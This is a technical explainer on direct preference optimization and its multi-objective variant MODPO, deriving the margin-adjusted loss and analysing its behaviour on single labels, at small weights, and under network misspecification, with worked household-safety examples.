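# Adding reward margins to the DPO loss to align a language model with several objectives

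## Preference data, implicit rewards and weighted objectives

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model directly on comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers use human comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

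In that form, DPO handles a single objective, which is whatever the labellers had in mind when they picked the better response. Developers usually want several things, such as useful answers and no assistance with harm, and these conflict on some prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) for this situation in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. MODPO trains on the preference labels for one objective and accounts for the others by subtracting a margin inside the DPO loss. The margin is a weighted difference in the other objectives' rewards between the two responses.

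### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$ and two responses, a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$. In the standard method, a supervised fine-tuned model writes both responses and a person picks the better one. The label records which response is better but not by how much, so it is the same whether the labeller finds the winner slightly clearer or the loser dangerous.

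To get from such choices to numbers, RLHF and DPO both usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a much older tool that statisticians also apply to sports results and psychological tests. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of choosing one response over another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

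Suppose a prompt asks how to remove a stripped screw, and answer A has a reward of 2.0 while answer B has a reward of 0.5. The reward gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that roughly 82 in 100 labellers will pick A.

Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons identify the scores only up to an additive constant. For language models, labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant $f(x)$ can be added to the rewards on each prompt without changing any predicted choice. A score of 2.0 on the screw question and 1.0 on a request for a poem therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly notes that, in practice, a reward model's scores are comparable only between items that similar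 training comparisons connect.

The scale of the rewards, by contrast, is not arbitrary. Doubling the reward gap from 1.5 to 3.0 raises the predicted share for A from 82% to 95%, so a reward function that ranks responses correctly but has the wrong scale gives the wrong probabilities.

The model can also represent only a single ranking of preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Fang and colleagues count such cycles among the model's main limitations.

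### The regularised objective and its optimum

Given a reward function, RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high reward without moving far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over responses that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so without the penalty the language model can drift to strange responses that score well, or collapse onto a few of them.

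This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. For a single prompt, putting the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so only the first term matters, and it reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is thus the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward / beta), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller beta makes the multiplier steeper and lets the trained model move further.

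Computing $Z(x)$ for a language model is infeasible because it requires summing over every string the model could produce. RLHF avoids this computation by sampling responses and updating the model with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Instead of asking which model is best for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given model is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging splits the reward into two terms:

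$$r(x,y) = s_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{with} \quad s_{\pi}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The first term, $s$, is the implicit reward of the response: beta times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. It needs only the probabilities that two models assign to the response. The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is still out of reach, but it depends on the prompt alone, and that is precisely the kind of constant that makes no difference to a Bradley-Terry probability. Write the equation once for the winner and once for the loser, subtract, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

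$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = s_{\pi^*}(x,y^+) - s_{\pi^*}(x,y^-)$$

The cancellation works only because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is to put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_{\pi_\theta}(x,y^+) - s_{\pi_\theta}(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

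The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit gap, the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the model being trained and the reference model. Each log-probability is a sum over the response's tokens, and the responses are fixed, so the model generates nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that using implicit rewards loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function matches some model's implicit reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

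In the screw example, training starts from the reference model, so the implicit gap is 0 and the predicted preference for A is 50%. If many labellers judge the pair and 82% choose A, the loss on that pair is lowest when the implicit gap equals the reward gap, 1.5. With beta at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the difference in log-ratios must reach 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, so the odds of A against B must rise by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. If the reference model made B four times as likely as A, the trained model should make A about five times as likely as B. At their default beta of 0.1, the same reward gap requires a factor of more than three million.

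Most real datasets have one label per pair, so the target of 1.5 no longer applies, and the loss on a pair keeps falling however large the implicit gap grows. In practice, the gap stays limited because one network has to fit many similar pairs, some with opposite labels, and because training stops. These limits can fail. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fisch and others in which implicit rewards head towards infinity and even the preferred responses end up with almost no probability.

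DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma$ of the negative implicit reward gap, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order get the most weight, and the weight falls as the ranking improves. The weight is 0.82 when the gap is −1.5, 0.5 at the start of training and 0.18 once the gap reaches 1.5. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model degenerated.

The DPO loss measures everything relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model made B fifty times as likely as A. A twentyfold shift in the odds toward A meets DPO's target exactly but still leaves B about two and a half times as likely. The exact RLHF optimum leaves B ahead in the same cases, as Yang and colleagues grant. They nevertheless conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the optimum makes each winner more likely than its loser. That goes too far, because the subtraction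 above holds whichever response is more likely. It is safer to conclude that both methods inherit the reference model's tendencies, and that a low DPO loss does not by itself mean that the model would write the winner more often than the loser.

### Several objectives and one weighted sum

Suppose now that labellers judge helpfulness and safety separately, so that there are two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

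$$r_w(x,y) = w\, r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\, r_2(x,y)$$

The closed-form optimum holds for any reward function, including the weighted reward $r_w$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r_w/\beta)$ and rescales them. With more objectives, each has its own weight, and the weights sum to one.

In the screw example, suppose answer A recommends a drill but doesn't mention eye protection, so it scores 0.5 lower than B on safety. A scores 1.5 higher on helpfulness. The combined gap is $1.5w - 0.5(1-w)$, or $2w - 0.5$. A leads by 1.1 at $w = 0.8$, the two tie at $w = 0.25$, and B wins below that. The weight at which they tie depends on the units of the two rewards as much as on anyone's priorities, since doubling every safety score would move it to 0.4.

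Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) write in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that the weighted sum is still widely used, but that the effect of a weight is hard to predict. Someone who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and get a model that doesn't behave as they intended. Zhou and colleagues list a more basic limitation of MODPO, which is that a weighted sum assumes human preferences add up linearly.

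Because no weight is right for everyone, researchers often train models with a range of weights and compare them as a set. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates, so switching from one of them to a model that does better on one objective means doing worse on another.

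Whether sweeping $w$ from 0 to 1 finds the whole front depends on the shape of the problem. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, under regularity conditions, it does when each objective carries the KL penalty, because a change of variables makes the problem convex. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by assuming that the model can represent every distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum. But *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a front. These claims are compatible because the positive results concern exact optima over a rich enough class of models, whereas a finite network after imperfect training can have a front with non-convex parts.

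Even where the sweep works, evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced models. According to Jiang and colleagues, a small change in weight alters the model a great deal in some stretches of the front, while a large change barely alters it in others. A handful of weights can therefore leave much of a front unexplored.

### Reinforcement learning on several reward models

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which MODPO was designed to replace, does this with standard RLHF tools. Developers train one reward model per objective and fix a weight. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses, each reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO updates the language model to increase the weighted sum of the scores minus the KL penalty. To get the next point on the front, they change the weight and run the reinforcement learning again.

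In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) put PPO's memory needs at more than three times those of supervised fine-tuning. PPO keeps at least four models in memory: the language model being trained, a frozen reference model, a reward model, and a critic that estimates future reward. Each further objective can add another reward model. For Llama 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the researchers estimated that full fine-tuning needed 220 GB, while the graphics processors they used had 80 GB. Training only small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA, reduced this to 68 GB.

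PPO was also unstable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes how over-optimisation could trap a model in fixed patterns of text, and Santacroce and colleagues saw PPO make models worse by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Zhou and colleagues argued that conflicting objectives increase this instability.

Training a separate model for each weighting also takes many runs. A grid of weights in steps of 0.2 has 6 settings for two objectives, 21 for three and 56 for four. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) called this strategy "unscalable" in deep learning because of the computing, memory and engineering it requires, and in some of their comparisons they had the resources to run only the equal weighting. They proposed training one network per reward and averaging the networks' parameters instead.

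Part of this argument has since weakened. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, that do not use a critic. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) ran multi-objective reinforcement learning on a seven-billion-parameter model with a single workstation GPU. The number of runs remains a problem, and Kim and colleagues (2026) still motivate their work by the burden of training, evaluating and deploying a model for each weighting. MODPO needs less computation per run because it removes the reinforcement learning, but it also requires a separate run for every weighting.

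## How the MODPO loss is derived and what it does to a single pair

DPO can learn from preference labels because the labels depend on the same reward that the model should maximize. With two objectives, the model should maximize the weighted reward $r_w$, but the labels depend on $r_1$ alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore derive the $r_1$ implied by the model and an already available $r_2$, then fit this implied $r_1$ to the labels.

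### From the weighted reward to the loss

Take helpfulness as the labelled objective, with reward $r_1$ and weight $w$, and harmlessness as the added objective, with reward $r_2$ and weight $1-w$. Let $\pi_w$ be the model that maximizes $r_w$ minus the KL penalty, which is the model MORLHF looks for. The rearrangement that led to DPO's implicit reward applies to the weighted reward as well:

$$w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y) = s_{\pi_w}(x,y) + \beta \log Z_w(x)$$

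Solving for the labelled objective's reward gives

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{1}{w}\Big[s_{\pi_w}(x,y) + \beta \log Z_w(x) - (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)\Big]$$

As in DPO, subtracting the loser's equation from the winner's removes $Z_w(x)$. Write $G$ for the implicit gap, $g_1$ for the labelled gap (the winner's $r_1$ minus the loser's) and $g_2$ for the added gap (the same difference in $r_2$). Then

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{w}\Big[G_{\pi_w} - (1-w)\,g_2\Big]$$

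Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers the winner with probability $\sigma(g_1)$, so the right-hand side can go inside $\sigma$ instead. Up to this point everything is exact, but it refers to the optimal model and the true added reward, and developers have neither. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_w$, and a margin reward model, $\hat r_2$, in place of $r_2$. They then choose the parameters that make the labels most likely:

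$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{G_\theta - m}{w}\right)\right], \qquad m = (1-w)\,\big[\hat r_2(x,y^+) - \hat r_2(x,y^-)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is the part of the implicit gap that harmlessness should account for. Subtracting $m$ from the implicit gap and dividing the result by $w$ gives the model's implied helpfulness gap. The labels are evidence about this helpfulness gap.

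Papers use "margin" for slightly different quantities, though the losses are the same. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the margin includes the division by $w$, while Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, use the word for the plain reward difference, before any weighting.

The implicit gap is $\beta$ times a difference in log-ratios, so the log-ratios now have the coefficient $\beta/w$ instead of DPO's $\beta$. This is because maximizing $w\,r_1$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence gives the same model as maximizing $r_1$ minus $\beta/w$ times the KL divergence. For helpfulness, halving the weight therefore has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

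With more than two objectives, $w$ becomes the weight of the labelled objective, and the margin becomes the weighted sum of all the other reward differences. Zhou and colleagues' PyTorch code implements the change to DPO in two extra lines. The first computes the margin from the scores of the margin reward models. The second subtracts the margin from the implicit gap and divides the result by $w$. Because the responses in the dataset and the margin reward models are fixed, a developer can score every response once and reuse the scores for each weighting.

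At $w = 1$ the margin is zero, $\beta/w$ equals $\beta$, and the loss is the DPO loss.

### The target for a single pair

If enough labellers judge a pair, the loss on it is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals the true labelled gap. Multiplying by $w$ and moving the margin to the other side gives the implicit gap at the optimum:

$$G = w\,g_1 + (1-w)\,g_2$$

This is the weighted reward gap, with $\hat r_2$ in place of $r_2$. The formula treats the two objectives alike, so with perfect reward models and unlimited data, it would not matter which objective supplied the labels and which supplied the margin.

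Suppose a prompt asks how to clear a blocked drain. Answer A recommends two chemical cleaners, one right after the other, and answer B recommends a plunger. A scores 1 higher than B on helpfulness ($g_1 = 1$), so 73% of labellers pick it as the more helpful answer, and A is the winner on the helpfulness label. A scores 3 lower on harmlessness ($g_2 = -3$), because some mixtures of cleaners give off poisonous gas.

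With equal weights, the target implicit gap is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-3) = -1$. With beta at 0.1, the target difference in log-ratios is −10, so the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B should be lower than the reference model's by a factor of about 22,000. DPO on the same labels has a target gap of +1, or a log-ratio difference of +10, and would raise the odds by the same factor. MODPO should therefore move the model away from A, the response that most labellers chose.

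The target for this pair at weight $w$ is $4w - 3$, which changes sign at $w = 0.75$. The trained model should favour A more than the reference model did when $w$ is above 0.75, and less when it is below.

### How the loss can move a model against its labels

It is not obvious how a loss that treats A as the winner could teach the model to favour B. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\beta}{w}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{m - G_\theta}{w}\right)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-|x)\Big]$$

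This gradient has the same form as the one Rafailov and colleagues gave for DPO. The bracket is the direction that makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The two factors in front of it are positive for every value of $m$, including negative ones, so a step of gradient descent on a pair always pushes the model towards the labelled winner. The margin changes only the strength of that push.

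The reversal in the drain example comes from the other 27% of labellers, who choose B from the same two answers. In their pairs B is the winner and A is the loser, so the margin changes sign along with the other terms, from −1.5 to +1.5.

At the start of training the implicit gap is zero. For a pair labelled in A's favour, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the gradient is $-1.5/0.5 = -3$, so the gradient weight is $\sigma(-3)$, or 0.05. For a pair labelled in B's favour, the weight is $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95. Out of 100 labels, 73 push towards A with a weight of 0.05 each and 27 push towards B with a weight of 0.95, so the total push towards B is about seven times stronger. The model moves towards B until the implicit gap reaches −1. At that gap the weights are 0.27 for pairs labelled in A's favour and 0.73 for pairs labelled in B's favour, and $73 \times 0.27$ equals $27 \times 0.73$, so the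 pushes cancel.

The margin can be read as setting how unexpected each label is. Because A is much more harmful, a model that still treats the two answers alike implicitly rates A as far more helpful, by a gap of 3. A gap that large implies that 95% of labellers would choose A. Only 73% do, so B is chosen much more often than predicted, and training lowers the model's estimate of A.

The table below gives the same calculation for other weights, at the start of training and with $\beta = 0.1$. The last column is the average push, which combines the factor $\beta/w$, the gradient weights and the 73:27 split. Positive values favour A.

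| $w$ | Target implicit gap | Target log-ratio gap | Gradient weight if A is the winner | Gradient weight if B is the winner | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.023 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.044 |
| 0.25 | −2 | −20 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | −0.108 |
| 0.1 | −2.6 | −26 | below $10^{-11}$ | almost 1 | −0.269 |

Zhou and colleagues report that training accuracy follows much the same curve under the MODPO loss as under the DPO loss, and take this as evidence that the margin and the weighting leave training stable. That seems fair, but it is weaker evidence that models reach their targets. At $w = 0.5$, the expression inside the loss for the drain pair is +3 before any training, so a classifier built on it already gets the majority label right.

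### One label per pair

The argument so far assumes that labellers disagree at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With a single label per pair, the implicit gap has no finite target, just as in DPO. If the label on the drain pair favours A and no other pair resembles it, nothing pushes the model towards B, and the figure of −1 does not affect where the gap ends up.

The gradient on the drain pair still points in the wrong direction, but the margin makes it weaker. At $w = 0.5$, it starts at about a fifth of its strength under DPO, after accounting for the larger factor $\beta/w$.

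Similar pairs with opposite labels can restore the target. For example, a dataset might contain 100 prompts about household jobs, each with a riskier and slightly more helpful answer, a safer answer, and a single label. Around 73 of the labels favour the riskier answer and 27 the safer one. If the network treats the prompts alike, the implicit gap settles near −1 on all of them, as it would if 100 labellers had judged one pair. If the network has the capacity and training time to memorize each label, the gap goes to plus infinity on 73 prompts and minus infinity on the other 27. The theory describes the first case. Dataset size, training length and how far the network generalizes determine which case a developer gets, but the derivation includes none of them.

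Deterministic labels pose an even harder problem. Tsoi and Dönmez build their pairs from ratings of individual responses, such as human scores from 0 to 4, and label the higher-scoring response the winner, so a one-point lead and a four-point lead produce the same label. If similar answers always get scores in the same order, there are no opposite labels from which to estimate the size of the gap.

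*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) credits Azar and colleagues with observing that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, so the optimal model never produces the losing response, whatever the value of beta. The same is true of MODPO. If the labels unanimously favour A, MODPO infers that A is infinitely more helpful, and its result is consistent with that inference. Multiplying the infinite gap by any positive $w$ leaves it infinite, so no finite harmlessness gap can outweigh it, and the choice of $w$ no longer affects which response wins.

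Fisch and colleagues prove a version of this for finite data. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Every global minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite implicit gap on every training pair. This holds for any beta, which can only slow the gap's growth. They think the assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because preference datasets typically have one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters. Their theorem concerns DPO, but the argument also applies to MODPO. MODPO subtracts a finite margin and divides by a positive $w$ inside the sigmoid, and $-\log\sigma$ still reaches zero only at infinity.

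So with one label per pair, the margin mostly affects which pairs the model learns first. Suppose the winner of a second pair is better by 1 on helpfulness and by 3 on harmlessness. At $w = 0.5$, this pair's gradient weight starts at 0.95, twenty times that of the drain pair. Early in training, the model therefore learns mainly from pairs whose winner is also the safer response. If it learns a general tendency towards safe answers, that tendency may spread to the drain question and reverse the preference there. This plausibly explains why MODPO can work on ordinary datasets, but it depends on generalization and on stopping training in time, and the optimum of the loss doesn't guarantee either.

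Training may not go far enough to reverse many pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2-7B with DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset and tracked which response in each training pair the model ranked higher. Before overfitting, DPO rarely changed the order. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the gap widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. These runs had a single objective, and the labels agreed with the target ranking. MODPO sometimes needs to reverse a pair so that its order contradicts the label, which is presumably harder.

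Other losses avoid the infinite target. Identity preference optimization (IPO), as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes it, replaces $-\log\sigma(G)$ with the squared loss $(G-1)^2$, which gives each pair a finite target of 1. It is meant to stop DPO from overfitting when preferences are deterministic. Inside MODPO, such a loss would be minimized at $(G - m)/w = 1$, or $G = w + m$. For the drain pair at equal weights, that is $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, so the squared loss pushes the gap against the label until it reaches $-1$, even with no dissenting labellers. This assumes that every winner leads by exactly 1 on the labelled objective.

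Fisch and colleagues' own remedy is distillation, which first trains an explicit reward model on the labels and then fits the implicit reward gap to that model's reward gap with a squared loss. This performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data. However, it requires developers to train a reward model for the labelled objective, a step DPO was designed to avoid.

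### Weights near zero

The derivation divides by $w$, so it fails at $w = 0$. This is expected, because the labelled reward then has no part in $r_w$ and the labels contain no information about the model that training should find. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore define the loss only for weights above 0 and up to 1.

As $w$ approaches zero, the loss on a pair, multiplied by $w$, approaches the hinge $\max(0,\, m - G)$. Multiplying by $w$ doesn't move the minimum. Any pair whose implicit gap $G$ is below the margin $m$ has its full effect on training, while a pair above the margin has no effect. If labellers split on a pair, the two hinges meet at $G = g_2$, whether the split is 60:40 or 95:5. This is the right gap for a model meant to optimise only the added objective. With a single label there is only one hinge, and the loss is zero for every implicit gap above the margin.

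The bottom row of the table shows that $w = 0.1$ is already close to this limit. The average push is about twelve times as strong as under DPO, and nearly all of it comes from the labels that favour B. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which Tsoi and Dönmez used, largely compensate for a constant factor in the gradient, but they can't restore the information in the labels that now get a weight of zero. The loss also multiplies any error in the margin by $1/w$.

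To get a model for $w = 0$, developers can use the margin reward model itself if it is a language model. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on the harmlessness labels and used its implicit reward as $\hat r_2$. According to DPO's theory, that model is already optimal for harmlessness alone. In their long-form question answering experiments, they took the margin from public reward models that only score text, and the lowest weight they trained with was 0.1.

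Tsoi and Dönmez did the same for $w = 0$, and their results suggest that this endpoint may not connect smoothly with the other weights. They trained one model directly at $w = 0.1$ and compared it with the nearest existing model, which under their selection rule was the one at $w = 0$. The distance between the two models' reward-model scores was much larger than in the same test at other weights. They ran each setting with only one random seed, and the front may just be steep there. The two training procedures may also produce different models even where they should converge in theory. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that an objective weight is "not a promise", since models trained with the same nominal weight behaved differently depending on which pairs fit within the length limit and how the models generated text.

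### Proposition 1 and its conditions

Zhou and colleagues back the loss with a formal result, their Proposition 1. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, which leaves the optimal model unchanged. The proposition takes a reference model, a positive beta and an arbitrary function $g(x,y)$. It then says that for every reward function $r$ there is some model $\pi$ for which

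$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - g(x,y)$$

is equivalent to $r$.

The proof starts by treating $r + g$ as a new reward function. Like any reward function, it has an optimal model, and by the usual rearrangement $r + g$ equals that model's implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting $g$ and $\beta \log Z(x)$ from both sides gives the expression in the proposition on the right. The left-hand side becomes $r - \beta \log Z(x)$, which is $r$ minus a term that depends only on the prompt.

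Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/w$ and $g$ with $(1-w)\,r_2/w$ in this expression gives the labelled reward that the MODPO loss fits to the data. Subtracting a margin therefore does not shrink the set of preferences that the method can represent. Whatever labellers mean by helpfulness, some model fits their labels perfectly, and if the margin uses the true $r_2$, that model is the MORLHF optimum.

The statement omits a condition in DPO's version, that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. MODPO needs this condition too, because the log-ratio is otherwise undefined. The condition is mild, since a language model's output layer gives every token nonzero probability, but many responses are so improbable that no realistic amount of training would get the model to produce them.

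The proposition holds for an arbitrary function $g$, including a harmlessness reward that is wrong. With a bad margin reward model, some language model still fits the helpfulness labels perfectly, but it is the optimum for the wrong combined reward. A good fit to the labels is therefore no evidence that the margin is right.

The proposition's "some model" is also drawn from all possible distributions over responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive the closed-form optimum for what they call a general non-parametric policy class, in which training can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A network with a fixed number of parameters can't do this. The proposition proves that the model exists, but not that training on a finite dataset will find it.

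### Networks that cannot represent the optimum

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what DPO does when no setting of the network's parameters produces the optimal model. An estimator is misspecified if the truth lies outside the set of answers it can produce. DPO can learn only rewards that its network can express as implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, among these, it selects the one whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. DPO therefore finds the true reward if the network can express it, but otherwise the result depends on which pairs the developers collected.

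The main example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The network has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second, which is the best one. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, and labellers mostly prefer the first, DPO raises $\theta$ to match their preferences, which makes the best response less likely than it was under the reference model.

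When beta is 10, for example, DPO lowers the expected reward from 1 to about 0.97, whereas the RLHF optimum for the same network would raise it to about 1.02. If most comparisons are between the first and second responses instead, DPO raises the expected reward.

Here the data are unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the optimization is perfect, and the reference model covers every response, so the usual sources of error are absent.

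Gopalan and colleagues analyse DPO, but their example carries over easily to MODPO. Suppose the three responses have combined rewards of 1, 2 and 0 at some weighting, and the margin is exactly right. If nearly all pairs compare the first response with the third, MODPO training pushes the gap in combined reward between them toward its correct value of 1. The network can do this only by making the second response less likely. A perfect margin does not prevent this, because the problem is the limited set of models the network can represent.

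It is harder to judge how much this affects a real language model. The example relies on a one-parameter network, and most of the analysis is local, meaning that it holds when beta is large enough to keep the trained model near the reference model. Zhou and colleagues set beta to 0.1 and 0.5, but they, like Tsoi and Dönmez, trained only LoRA adapters, which restrict how the model can change. Infinite gaps, the previous failure, arise when the network is flexible enough to fit each training pair separately, whereas misspecification arises when it is too rigid. A large network may well suffer from both, since it can memorize ten thousand pairs and still be unable to set the probabilities of all possible responses independently.

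Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable variable for each response in the dataset. The difference between the winner's variable and the loser's goes inside $\sigma$, in the same place as MODPO's margin, and accounts for the part of the reward that the network can't express. A penalty restricts the variables to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF optimum.

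Training Llama 3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions in law, chemistry and other subjects. The result fits the theory, although extra variables in the loss could also help in other ways, such as by reducing the effect of wrong labels.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists MODPO among the methods whose derivations assume that the network can represent the optimum. It compares DPO with two-stage RLHF when that assumption fails. If the reward model can express the true reward but the language model can't express the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model falls short, the order reverses. If both fall short, either method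 can do better.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and an online form of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better than DPO when the first half of the language model's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was restricted instead. MODPO learns the labelled objective directly, as DPO does, and takes the added objective from a separate reward model, as RLHF does, so it seems open to DPO's weakness on the labelled objective and RLHF's weakness on the added one.

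Shi and colleagues also explain why a language model is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a language model assigns probabilities one token at a time. To express the same preference, it must compute at each token how well the reference model's possible continuations would score, which is a more complicated function even when the reward is simple.

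The extra complexity also means DPO needs more data. In a constructed two-token task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$ with $n$ labelled pairs, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error would be roughly fourteen times as large, ignoring constants. In the researchers' experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, for labels of both overall quality and safety. Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments are within that range, with 8,000 of their 10,000 pairs used for training.

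### Responses that the dataset leaves out

The MODPO loss depends only on differences between two responses to the same prompt. Even for an unrestricted model, it therefore determines the model uniquely only if chains of comparisons link every response the model could give to each prompt. Typical datasets have one or a few pairs per prompt, which is too few to link them all.

In the drain example, the target is a log-ratio difference of −10. The model can reach it by making B more likely and A less likely, which is what a developer would hope for. It can also lower A's probability and leave B's unchanged, or make both less likely, for example A by a factor of $e^{12}$ and B by a factor of $e^{2}$. All three give the same loss on the pair. In the last case, most of B's original probability goes to answers that no labeller has seen and the margin reward model has never scored, and these may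 be sensible or worse than A.

Fisch and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions as before, the global minima of the DPO loss include models that give almost all their probability to responses that never appear in the training data and almost none to the winners. The loss can still reach its minimum as long as the losers' probabilities approach zero faster than the winners'. Adding a margin doesn't prevent this, because the margin also depends only on the two responses in the pair.

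MORLHF scores responses that the model generates during training, so the harmlessness reward model can penalize a new kind of harmful answer when it appears. However, the model can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors. MODPO uses its margin reward model to score only the responses in the dataset, where the scores are more likely to be accurate. This prevents the model from exploiting errors on other responses, but it also means the reward model can't correct the model on those responses.

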